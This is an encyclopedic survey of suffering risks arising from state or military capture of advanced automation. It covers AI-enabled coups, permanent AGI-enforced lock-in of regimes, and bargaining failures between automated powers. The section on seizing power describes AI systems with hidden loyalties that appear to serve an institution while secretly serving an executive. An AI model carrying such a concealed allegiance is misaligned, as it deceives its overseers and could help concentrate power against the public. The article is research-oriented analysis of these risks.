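# Suffering risks from state or military control of advanced automation

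## What suffering risks are, and where states and armies enter

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a vastly greater scale than any in the past or present. The idea took shape in the 2010s among a small group of researchers, most of whom write about artificial intelligence (AI), the settlement of space, and the treatment of animals and artificial minds. They also discuss governments and armies, but seldom as their main subject. States matter here because they can afford machines that do the work of soldiers, police and officials, they claim the right to use force, and some have used it with great cruelty. The question is whether a government, an army or a military alliance in control of such machines could cause suffering on that scale, and how.

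### Competing definitions

Writers on s-risks set the threshold in different places. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) describes events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk for newcomers, uses the same words. Both define significance relative to expected future suffering, which is the suffering that people or their successors could influence in each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is. Whether something counts as an s-risk therefore depends partly on one's forecasts, and two people who agree on every fact about a tyranny can disagree about whether it is one. Someone who thinks humanity will probably settle the galaxy will find a thousand-year tyranny on Earth negligible by comparison, while someone who thinks humanity will never leave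 the planet may find that it makes up much of the expected total.

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Baumann requires an s-risk to involve suffering several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above its current level. He concludes that factory farming does not qualify. This is a strict standard, given that the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023).

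Other definitions compare future suffering with past suffering. *'S-risks'*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets the threshold at vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Baumann himself used nearly the same definition in a 2022 book, and the philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes it as his general explanation of the term in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* (2025). The 80,000 Hours profile also notes that people often use the term for an outcome so bad that extinction would be better, which is a judgement about value rather than size.

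The choice of baseline matters more for states than for most other causes. A regime has to be enormous to count as a suffering risk if the baseline is the current level of suffering, but a moderate-sized one could in principle count by lasting long enough if the baseline is the accumulated suffering of the past.

An s-risk also differs from a risk of extinction, since somebody has to be alive to suffer. The older term "existential risk" made the two easy to confuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups extinction with futures of extreme suffering. A page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, treats s-risks as one kind of existential risk under Bostrom's wording, but Althaus and Gloor describe a case that falls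 outside it. In their example, an event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to a future with 10^35 happy ones. There is one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, so civilisation keeps almost all of its potential, yet the suffering is immense. Knutsson agrees that such mixed outcomes count as s-risks. A single tyrannical power in one corner of a thriving civilisation could therefore amount to an s-risk. Conversely, a permanent dictatorship over a modest population might end humanity's prospects, and so be an existential catastrophe, while causing far less suffering than an s-risk involves.

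### Baumann's classes and risk factors

Baumann sorts s-risks by the way in which the suffering comes about, and most later writers have kept his three classes.

An incidental s-risk is one in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Whoever causes it is indifferent, or would prefer a painless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires. Baumann gives three motives that could lead to such suffering: production, where misery accompanies the cheapest way of making something, as on factory farms; the search for information, as in experiments on beings that can feel; and entertainment. An agential s-risk is one in which an agent causes suffering on purpose, as an end or as a tactic. The motive may be sadism, hatred of an outgroup or the wish to punish. Agential s-risks also include wartime threats to bring about the worst possible outcome unless the other side yields,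 even where nobody involved wants the suffering for its own sake. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. The standard example is wild animals in pain on a great many planets.

States can cause suffering in the first two classes. A government that ran its economy on digital minds (minds that run on computers and might be able to feel) and never asked whether they suffered would create an incidental risk. A government that tormented captives as punishment, or prepared mass torment as a threat against an enemy, would create an agential one. States can't cause natural s-risks, by definition. If a government spread wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

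The line between incidental and agential harm is not sharp. Baumann counts indifference as a cause of incidental harm, but the 80,000 Hours summary of his scheme lists indifference to other groups as a cause of agential harm. DiGiovanni treats the suffering under slavery as mostly unintended by slaveholders, except for corporal punishment. A state that lived off forced labour would cause both kinds of harm, since the workers' exhaustion would be incidental and the floggings deliberate.

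Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses, and warns that all of them together may cover only a small fraction of the ways an s-risk could arise. Partly for that reason he turned in 2019 from scenarios to risk factors, conditions that make s-risks likelier or worse without being disasters in themselves. There are four in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*:

- advanced technology, above all the ability to settle space and to run detailed simulated minds;
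- a lack of efforts at prevention, whether from ignorance, from indifference or from competition that leaves no time for precautions;
- weak security and law enforcement against those who want to do harm;
- polarisation, with factions whose values have little in common.

Knutsson's later survey of the literature lists conflict and malevolent actors as separate factors, alongside technology, space settlement and the lack of prevention. Baumann's typology had already identified powerful people with psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits as a key aggravating factor for agential s-risks.

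States affect all of these, but not always in the same direction. An arms race between governments is a clear example of the competition that crowds out precaution. But states also enforce the law, and Baumann regards the collapse of law enforcement as a danger. He adds that strong military defences may be a greater worry than strong attacking forces, because a power that is safe from invasion cannot be deterred from what it does inside its own territory.

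Baumann also guesses that the factors compound, so that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. He reasons that the absence of one factor can make up for the presence of others. Without advanced technology, the possible amount of suffering stays limited however hostile the factions are, and enforcing a few basic rules against deliberate harm might prevent the worst even in a divided world. If, for example, each factor doubled the expected harm regardless of the others, one factor would multiply it by two and all four by sixteen, which is eight times as much harm. Baumann offers no such model and no data, and his estimate is a judgement about how societies compensate for their weaknesses. If he is right, the cases to worry about are those in which one event brings several factors together, and a hostile faction seizing automated force could be such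 an event.

### Capture

Capture means that a government, army, alliance or faction controls advanced automation and others can no longer check that control. The word covers two events that are easy to confuse.

A state might nationalise the companies that build automated systems, buy up their output or develop its own, until no court, parliament, firm or foreign power can restrain how it uses them. A faction, such as a president's circle, a general staff or the managers of an AI company, could also attempt a coup using machines instead of the soldiers that earlier plotters needed. State control may lead to such a coup. If a legislature votes in good faith for an automated army, a small group inside the government can later turn that army on the legislature.

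In both cases the danger comes from the lack of checks on power, not the size of the arsenal. A government with a monopoly on automated weapons may still answer to voters and judges, and by Baumann's reasoning about law enforcement, its strength could even lower the risk.

The s-risk literature touches on this subject but does not address it directly. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that AI, better surveillance, and new nuclear or biological weapons may concentrate power among those who develop and control them, which could lead to a permanent totalitarian dictatorship. DiGiovanni recommends that AI laboratories strengthen their security and internal checks and balances to keep malevolent people from gaining unchecked control. Neither describes how a coup or military takeover would unfold, so one has to draw on work about coups, wars, and dictatorships by people who were not thinking about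 s-risks.

A regime that captures advanced automation and relies on automated soldiers needs them to obey. This requires intent-aligned AI, which does what its operator wants, whatever that is. The danger is therefore the reverse of a common picture of AI risk, in which machines escape their makers. DiGiovanni's guide states that solving alignment with human intent is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI, and that progress on it could give malevolent actors control over a powerful technology. Success in this branch of AI safety would then remove a technical obstacle to capture, though it would also reduce the danger from systems that obey nobody.

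How military alliances affect these risks is a matter of inference, since neither Baumann's typology nor DiGiovanni's guide discusses them. An alliance can pool computer chips, factories, data and bases that no member has alone, so whoever captured its joint command would have a wider reach than someone who captured a single national government. Alliances can also weaken outside checks, because a neighbour that would otherwise have resisted a captured government may have a treaty duty to supply it. But allies can also refuse orders, withhold spare parts and inspect one another, at least while each keeps its own forces. Where two alliances confront each other, a dispute between minor members can draw in the automated forces of all the others.

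### A regime of 26 million people over a thousand years

To gauge how far a captured state would be from an s-risk, suppose that a regime rules a constant population of 26 million, roughly that of North Korea, for 1,000 years, and that every year of every life is miserable. The total is 26 billion person-years of misery.

The person-years lived under the regime over its thousand years come to about 0.7% of all human life so far. About 117 billion people have been born since modern humans appeared around 190,000 BCE, according to *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* by the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation. If they lived 30 years each on average, their lives total about 3.5 trillion person-years.

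Both inputs are uncertain. PRB's demographers start from two people, assume steady growth within each period, and apply a birth rate of 80 per 1,000 people a year until 1 CE. They concede that they may have undercounted. In Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, the writer calls 117 billion far too small. Fabiano and Clare (2023) give a plausible range of 50 to 150 billion in *The scope of human experience*, a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*.

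As for the 30 years per life, Our World in Data puts world life expectancy at 32 in 1900, and the estimates that Fabiano and Clare collect for earlier periods mostly lie between 20 and 36. Their period-by-period calculation gives a total of 3.7 trillion life-years, including the years that people now alive can still expect to live. PRB assumes a life expectancy of only about ten years for most of human history. Fabiano and Clare think that implausible, but calculate that it would lower the total to 2.5 trillion, which would make the regime's share just over 1%. Even with only 50 billion births at 30 years each, the share would be 1.7%.

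A weakness of the comparison is that it sets misery against all of life, including the happy years. Past misery would be a better benchmark, but no good estimate of it exists. Fabiano and Clare attempt one for slavery. They give a figure of 850 million life-years and describe it as nearly a quarter of all life-years, but 850 million is about 0.02% of 3.7 trillion, and a quarter would be closer to 850 billion. If they meant billions, which seems likelier, the imagined regime would add about 3% to the time that people have spent enslaved. If they meant millions, it would be about 30 times that total. Measured against past misery, then, the regime might look much larger than 0.7%. It would still not be several orders of magnitude worse than the present, since 26 million people are about 0.3% of those now alive.

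Longer duration or larger numbers change the picture as follows, with 3.5 trillion person-years as the benchmark throughout.

| Population in misery | Duration | Person-years | Compared with all human life so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 1,000 years | 26 billion | 0.7% |
| 26 million | 135,000 years | 3.5 trillion | equal |
| 8 billion | 1,000 years | 8 trillion | 2.3 times |
| 3.5 trillion | 1,000 years | 3.5 quadrillion | 1,000 times |

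A regime of 26 million would need to last 135,000 years, about 70% of the time modern humans have existed, just to equal the benchmark. A world government that kept all eight billion people in misery would equal it in about 440 years, and over a millennium it would probably satisfy a definition based on exceeding the human past. It is doubtful that it would exceed that past "vastly", and including animal suffering in the benchmark weakens the case further. The scenario in the last row would meet most thresholds, but it requires a population more than 400 times the present one, which biological humans on Earth could not supply.

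For this reason Knutsson singles out the capacity to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor. Even if a fixed number of victims had horrible and very long lives, the total would be small compared with what a growing number makes possible. Digital minds would provide that growth if they can suffer, which DiGiovanni describes as philosophically controversial. Settling space would provide it for minds of any kind. The 80,000 Hours profile likewise goes from discussing a perpetual dictatorship to considering what would happen if it learned to settle space. A regime with advanced technology might also make the suffering more intense, which person-years don't measure and for which there is no accepted scale.

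A captured state of ordinary size would therefore be an atrocity but not an s-risk. It matters here because it might become one if its rulers could not be removed and later acquired the means to create minds or leave the planet.

### States and war in the literature

Early writing on suffering risks contains little about states or armies. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that space colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, regardless of whose values shaped it. Althaus and Gloor, who made the case for a field of s-risk research five years later, worried mainly about a powerful AI system indifferent to suffering. They mention conflict in one sentence, about a ruthless faction that extorts concessions from a compassionate one by threatening to bring about something terrible. Baumann's typology has one paragraph on war and one on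 malevolent rulers, with Hitler and Stalin as examples.

A dispute over space colonisation made war more central to the discussion of s-risks. Phil Torres argued that settled worlds without a common authority would fall into catastrophic conflict, and that humanity should delay colonisation for as long as possible. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that s-risks belong in any discussion of the cosmic future but rejects his Hobbesian view as largely flawed. Baumann's 2019 work on risk factors then brought in arms races, policing and the balance between attack and defence. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which it still describes as influential in its *Research* catalogue. Its researchers are most interested in conflicts between AI systems. DiGiovanni applies political scientists'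 explanations of war between states to these conflicts, but says little about states themselves.

The Center for Reducing Suffering announced Baumann's book, *Avoiding the Worst*, in November 2022, and DiGiovanni's guide followed the next year. The guide has a few sentences on dictators, who might enjoy cruelty or inflict excessive punishments to display power, and who could continue indefinitely if their rule were stable. It discusses political institutions mainly as part of its proposed remedies, which include less polarisation, more international cooperation and stronger democracies.

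These gaps exist partly because the field is small, which 80,000 Hours put at fewer than 50 people worldwide. They are also partly deliberate. Baumann chose examples with animals and artificial minds as victims because he thought other people were more likely to neglect them, and he avoided detail on any one scenario for fear that a vivid story would seem more probable than it is. Those are reasonable choices for a survey, but they leave open how probable the political routes are.

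Among people who take those routes seriously, some think the main danger is a single regime that makes its rule permanent, because nobody could then correct its cruelties or mistakes. Others fear rivalry more, because automated powers that cannot trust one another to keep a bargain might fight indefinitely or carry out threats that no one wanted carried out. Others worry most about the character of rulers, and expect the worst from sadists and fanatics who gain machines that never refuse an order. Many s-risk researchers expect most future suffering to be a by-product of governments or economies using minds that can feel, without regard for their welfare. Sceptics reply that all these outcomes are too unlikely, or too hard to influence, to rank with extinction. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this position, guessing that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, while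 granting that so little research exists that it is hard to know.

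## The view that one regime could make its rule permanent

Dictatorships have so far been temporary, because soldiers change sides, rulers die and foreign armies invade. People who fear a permanent one argue that automation could remove each of these threats. A person or small group would have to seize power, rule without the population's cooperation, arrange for the regime to survive its founder, and either have no foreign rivals or be safe from them. These four steps depend on different technologies, some of which already exist.

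### Seizing power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how such a regime might begin. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The report starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been an important check on power. The report names three risk factors that could weaken this check once AI outperforms human experts.

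One is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution, meaning that the systems put that person's orders above the law and everyone else's instructions. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, since many people would press for military and government systems to obey the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedient machines. In one of their scenarios, officials make a coup possible without intending to. They rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Better rules are hard to write because the authorities disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and armies may not want weapons that can overrule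 their officers.

Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which a system might appear to serve an institution but actually serve someone else, most likely a senior executive of the company that built it. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a prominent system would take so much technical work that others would probably notice. They expect hidden loyalties to become easier to build in once AI systems do most of the development work. Detection methods will also improve, so the risk depends largely on whether auditors get tools and access as good as those of the people they audit.

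The remaining factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. If many people had these capabilities, they could keep one another in check. The report predicts that access will narrow, because rising costs and government centralisation would reduce the number of leading AI projects, and AI systems would replace the researchers within each project who now need to use the best models. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of an expert-level system, if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse, because a president or chief executive with sole use of those copies could ask them how to put loyal machines into the army.

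How much automation plotters need depends on how they try to take power. A military coup normally requires human soldiers, who rarely cooperate in established democracies. Once autonomous weapons have replaced enough of those soldiers, plotters need only control the machines, whether through the chain of command, hidden loyalties built into them, or hacking. They would not need the whole army, since some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 relied on a few battalions that could keep other units from intervening.

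A private force could be built even if the army had not automated. In the past, raising a private army took many people and a long time, and governments noticed. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research and then its factories. When it faces an antitrust case, its chief executive responds by manufacturing a fleet of drones. This route requires the most advanced technology. The company has to be years ahead of everyone else and own a large industrial base, and the government has to react too late.

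An elected leader could dismantle checks on power from the inside without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. Replacing officials with obedient AI systems would also remove people who might refuse an order or expose it. This would do the most damage in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. The report also draws an analogy with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might likewise have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

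The evidence for these routes is uneven. Conventional coups and the gradual removal of checks on power have happened many times. Researchers have demonstrated hidden loyalties in some laboratory experiments, but secret robot armies have no precedent. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on LessWrong, describes AI-enabled coups as a convincing threat model that has received little empirical study.

### Ruling without consent

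A new dictator usually depends on the people who made the coup possible and has to keep them content. Davidson and his co-authors think automation could end that dependence, because after taking power the leader could replace these helpers, including the closest allies, with AI systems.

Machines would have to replace soldiers, officials and workers at the same time. The regime needs a force that does not refuse orders. Stephen Clare (2024), in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, notes that military leaders have at times resisted commands they thought tyrannical, and that autonomous weapons would undermine this kind of resistance. The regime also needs an administration that carries out decisions without leaking or stalling, and an economy that keeps running when people strike, which requires machines that do physical as well as mental work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough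 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They add that robots would have to improve a great deal before they could match people at every task. If machines can't replace people in all three roles, the argument fails regardless of its later steps.

Automation has gone furthest in surveillance. Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how existing AI systems have sharply reduced the cost and labour. Governments can use the output of these systems for predictive policing, which lets them act against people before they have organised anything. The technology is sold internationally, so governments that have not historically been authoritarian can also get it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill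 and Fin Moorhouse expect further progress in lie detection and in automated searches for dissenters. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

MacAskill has since argued that a sufficiently advanced dictatorship might not need to watch anyone. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he predicts that most beings created after that point would be artificial and that their makers would choose their preferences. Rulers might eventually choose the preferences of human children too. A population designed to approve of its ruler would never rebel.

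*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It says that the technology crosses borders easily, that software cannot be threatened as people can, and that a regime may be unable to keep autonomous systems aligned with its values. Automation would also leave the regime with many unemployed and disaffected citizens. The objection about alignment is serious, because a dictator who replaces soldiers with machines that do not reliably obey still has an unreliable army. The objection about citizens is weaker. Angry people without work are dangerous to a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers, but much less dangerous to one that has automated both, though whether a government can do that is the point in dispute.

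### Outliving the ruler

Past rulers who solved all these problems still died. *The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), considers how a totalitarian state, which demands complete subservience from its people, might last indefinitely. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Caplan holds that such states have ended either because foreign powers defeated them in war or because new leaders relaxed the system. Clare adds internal resistance as a separate cause, and gives the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev as an example of failed succession.

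Caplan explained on the economics website Econlib (2005) why succession is so hard to manage. To last, a regime needs heirs who believe in it as firmly as the founders did. The surest way to get them would be to cut them off from the outside world. But a state that isolates its future leaders while freer countries exist will fall dangerously far behind those countries, so it has to let the heirs see how others live, and some of them stop believing in the regime. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps with succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no countries outside it.

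The technologies Caplan had in mind included genetic screening for personality. *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that Forethought hosts, proposed a more radical solution. It argues that a regime could hand its goals to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of to an heir. An AGI is an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Digital storage can hold a complicated set of values exactly, error correction can repair damage to the record, and copies in many places can protect it from accidents.

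Keeping copies at separate sites can make accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose a regime keeps ten copies, each site has a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the regime replaces lost copies annually. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20, and over a million years it is about one in 10^14. The calculation does not apply to an event that strikes every site at once. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore hold that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution.

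Preserving a set of goals does not ensure that anyone acts on them. MacAskill's summary of the argument describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely:

- It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
- It gives that AGI authority over the state, or designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes and stop anyone from building machines that do not.
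- It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
- It restarts the original from time to time to check whether the systems now in charge, which have gone on learning, still have the same goals.

He compares the last measure to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Such copying and checking is fairly ordinary engineering. It is harder to give the AGI the ruler's goals in the first place and have it apply them as the ruler would in situations nobody foresaw. If its makers got the goals slightly wrong, these safeguards would preserve the mistake.

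Other technologies could also keep death from ending a ruler's control. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might end ageing. A ruler could also alter his own mind so that no evidence would ever change his beliefs, which would remove the chance that he mellows over a long life. These possibilities are more speculative than an AGI that enforces a constitution, since they require brain science or medicine that nobody has.

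These writers use "lock-in" slightly differently, but it usually means a state of affairs that is very hard to leave. Finnveden and his co-authors say lock-in has happened once a very uncertain outcome becomes much less uncertain, even if the outcome itself is far in the future. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", partly because a ruler who is able to change course may never want to. He also cares more about which values survive than about which person or government does, so on his view a regime could fall and still have determined the future if its successors inherited its values.

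A ruler does not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty. His argument depends on each success securing a longer period than the last. If the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each period, it has about a 70% chance of lasting a thousand years, which takes seven periods. If every period lasted only ten years, it would have to survive a hundred of them, and the chance would fall to about 0.6%. MacAskill does not give these figures, and real odds would vary from one period to the next.

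### Outlasting rivals

A regime that had solved the problem of succession could still lose a war. It would avoid that danger if it dominated every other state, if a world government left no other states, or if its defences were so strong that nobody could invade.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short Forethought note by MacAskill and Hadshar, examines sudden domination. They describe it as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications. The first project to build AGI would by default decide what its systems obey. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project could soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond any human ability. It might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if no one had intended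 it.

They say this depends on the explosion being very fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one place, and that nobody yet knows whether it would be. They also describe checks, such as a government's ability to monitor a private company within its borders and take it over by force. Other countries can threaten a leading government with war, or refuse to supply parts for chip-making, until it shares its AI. These checks weaken if the project belongs to a coalition that already includes the whole chip supply chain. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill predicts more confidently that one country or group of allies will become far more powerful than all others, because even a small lead can become decisive when growth keeps accelerating.

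World government could also come about by agreement. Fear of pandemics, climate change or AI itself might persuade states to create strong international institutions, which a totalitarian movement could later capture, as such movements have captured national governments. Caplan repeated this warning on Econlib (2008), along with his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Clare quotes his conditional estimates, which put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and at 25% if it falls to one. This 250-fold difference is far larger than the effect of the technology he considers. Cheap genetic screening lowers his estimate to 3% if parents remain free to choose and raises it to 10% if governments regulate it heavily.

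A regime could last without ruling the world if defending territory took far fewer resources than conquering it. Under this condition, called defence dominance, even a fairly weak regime could survive among hostile neighbours. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage only until someone invented a way past them. MacAskill suggests the advantage could last indefinitely if it still held once no major technologies were left to invent, or if the distances between stars made settled systems very hard to attack. Defence dominance would also weaken Caplan's argument about heirs, because a state that cannot lose a war has less need to keep up with its rivals and so less reason to expose its future leaders to them.

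Clare combines these considerations in a rough calculation for the next century. He puts the chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that a leader or group then tries at 25%, and the chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed at 5%. The product is about 0.3%, which he gives as roughly 1 in 330. He says he is unsure of all three numbers. MacAskill gives a reason to raise the second. In his essay, he lists rulers who destroyed their opponents once they had the chance, from Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror, and infers that rulers who could entrench themselves would probably try. If an attempt were certain, Clare's total would rise to 1.25%.

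Caplan's 5% covers a period ten times as long as Clare's estimate does. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5% a century, close to Clare's figure. This agreement is weak support for either number because both are guesses, and anyone who expects AGI soon would put most of the risk in this century. MacAskill also estimates that about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be will disappear by 2100, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. His estimate is much larger, but it covers every lasting influence on the future, including good ones, rather than only tyranny.

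### Which steps need superhuman AI

Much of the argument does not depend on machines that surpass human experts.

| Step | Possible with existing technology or AI about as capable as people | Needs superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing power | Conventional coups; removal of checks by elected leaders; coups with robot soldiers that match human ones | Hacking most of an army at once; raising a private army quickly and in secret |
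| Ruling without consent | Mass surveillance, already in use; replacement of soldiers, officials and workers by machines that match them | Nothing essential |
| Outliving the ruler | Storage and copying of goals; enforcement by an AGI that reliably keeps to them | Probably an end to ageing, or the copying of minds |
| Outlasting rivals | World government by treaty; survival behind strong defences | Sudden domination of the world by one project |

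Being "about as capable as people" is a demanding condition when machines have to meet it as soldiers, officials and factory workers all at once. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all three of their risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than any then available. Surveillance and the gradual removal of checks on power come first, and a government could use them to keep power until the other technologies arrived. For this reason, MacAskill thinks the point of no return might come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

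The routes that avoid superhuman AI are also slower, which gives opponents more time. Clare's estimate is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist any attempt at permanent rule. A sudden intelligence explosion would leave much less time to resist.

### From permanence to a suffering risk

Permanent rule is not in itself an s-risk, because a permanent order could be decent or unremarkable. MacAskill's example of escape velocity is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted more than two centuries and could, he suggests, last far longer if AGI enforced them. Expecting astronomical suffering from permanent rule requires several further assumptions.

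Permanent rule is a suffering risk only if the subjects are miserable, and lasting tyranny does not guarantee that. Clare describes a stable totalitarian regime as a fate as bad as extinction or worse, with millions or billions of people trapped in terror. He is extrapolating from regimes that killed more than 100 million people in the 20th century, and those regimes relied on terror partly because their subjects could resist. If automation meant that a ruler no longer needed anyone's cooperation, the ruler would have less use for terror, and MacAskill's designed population might be perfectly content. But the ruler would also have less reason to keep people fed and healthy, so the outcome would depend more on what the ruler wanted.

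MacAskill thinks a global dictator is more likely than the average person to have malevolent traits (psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism), and so more likely to do something like torturing enemies for entertainment. This claim is about who wins power, so explaining how a regime could make its rule permanent provides no evidence for or against it.

Permanent rule also requires that the ruler never has a change of heart. A dictator could come to regret their rule and give up power, and MacAskill accepts that this might keep the future open. He thinks it unlikely, because moral progress often comes from having to defend one's views against critics, whom a dictator can avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", which 80,000 Hours applies to perpetual totalitarianism, centres on this loss of any chance of recovery. But Ord's category is existential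 risk, which need not involve vast suffering.

Finally, an s-risk requires an enormous number of victims. In one of Clare's scenarios, a single large country entrenches its government permanently while the rest of the world goes on as before. A regime of that size would fall far short of an s-risk unless it went on to settle space or create digital minds. Clare calls the second possibility "digital totalitarianism", in which a state denies protection to AI systems that deserve moral consideration and uses them for national goals in ways that make them suffer.

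## The view that rivalry between automated powers is the greater danger

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have worried more about a multipolar world, in which several powers remain and none can overrule the rest, than about a permanent world government, which would have no rivals to fight. They argue that these powers could cause the worst suffering even if none of them wanted it.

In the preface to its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that threats against altruistic values, whether made by AI agents or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The agenda, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), deals mainly with AI systems that pursue large goals of their own. But Clifton points out that the same failures of cooperation could occur among people who use powerful but narrower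 tools. Governments with automated armies would fit that description, though applying his reasoning to them is partly inference.

### Why rational powers fight

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. Clifton starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon that treats war as a failure of bargaining.

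Suppose blocs A and B dispute territory and resources worth 100 units. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 units whoever wins. On average, fighting leaves A with 60 − 10 = 50 units and B with 40 − 10 = 30. Both sides therefore do better than war under any division that gives A between 50 and 70 units. This range is 20 units wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting, so some acceptable division exists as long as war causes any losses.

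Fearon gave three reasons why rational powers might fail to agree on one. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to exaggerate it, they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. Clifton gives little weight to indivisibility, because the two sides could decide the winner by chance. In an example he takes from the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries that trust the same war simulator run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. In the case above, A would then expect 60 units and B 40, instead of 50 and 30. But the loser would have to hand over the territory without a fight, so this solution also depends on both sides keeping their word.

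Automation affects the calculation most directly through the cost of fighting. If robots replace soldiers and cut each side's cost from 10 to 2, A expects 58 from war and B expects 38, and the range of deals both would accept shrinks to between 58 and 62. Small errors of judgement can then lead to war. Suppose A believes it has a 65% chance of winning, while B correctly puts A's chance at 60%. At the old cost, A would insist on at least 55 and B would concede up to 70, so they could still reach a deal. At the new cost, A would insist on at least 63 and B would concede no more than 62, so they fight. The two sides could overrate their chances by a combined 20 percentage points before automation and still find a deal, but by only 4 afterwards.

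The model includes only the losses that matter to whoever decides on war, so cheaper armies make war more likely only if they reduce those losses overall. A ruler with robot soldiers might lose little in a war in which civilians suffer as much as ever. But if fighting between automated powers risked nuclear retaliation, or the destruction of factories that both rulers needed, the rulers would stand to lose more and the room for a settlement would grow.

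### When one side is gaining strength

A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, standard theories of international relations hold that such problems are the main reason nations find it hard to avoid conflict indefinitely.

Suppose that war again costs each bloc 10 units, and that both know A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, perhaps because A is about to deploy much better AI. They have time to divide only 10 of the 100 units before that happens. B can expect 30 units if it fights now. If it waits, it can secure at most those 10 units and must then bargain over the other 90 with a much stronger opponent. A war over the 90 would win B an average of 9 units at a cost of 10, so B would give them up rather than fight, and A can take them all. B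 therefore attacks at once. Attacking would still be better for B even if it bargained well later, because A would concede at most 19 units to avoid a war, which would bring B's total to 29.

If A could permanently guarantee B 40 units, each bloc would be 10 units better off than if they fought. But A will have no reason to keep such a promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. Neither side has misjudged anything, so better intelligence would not help.

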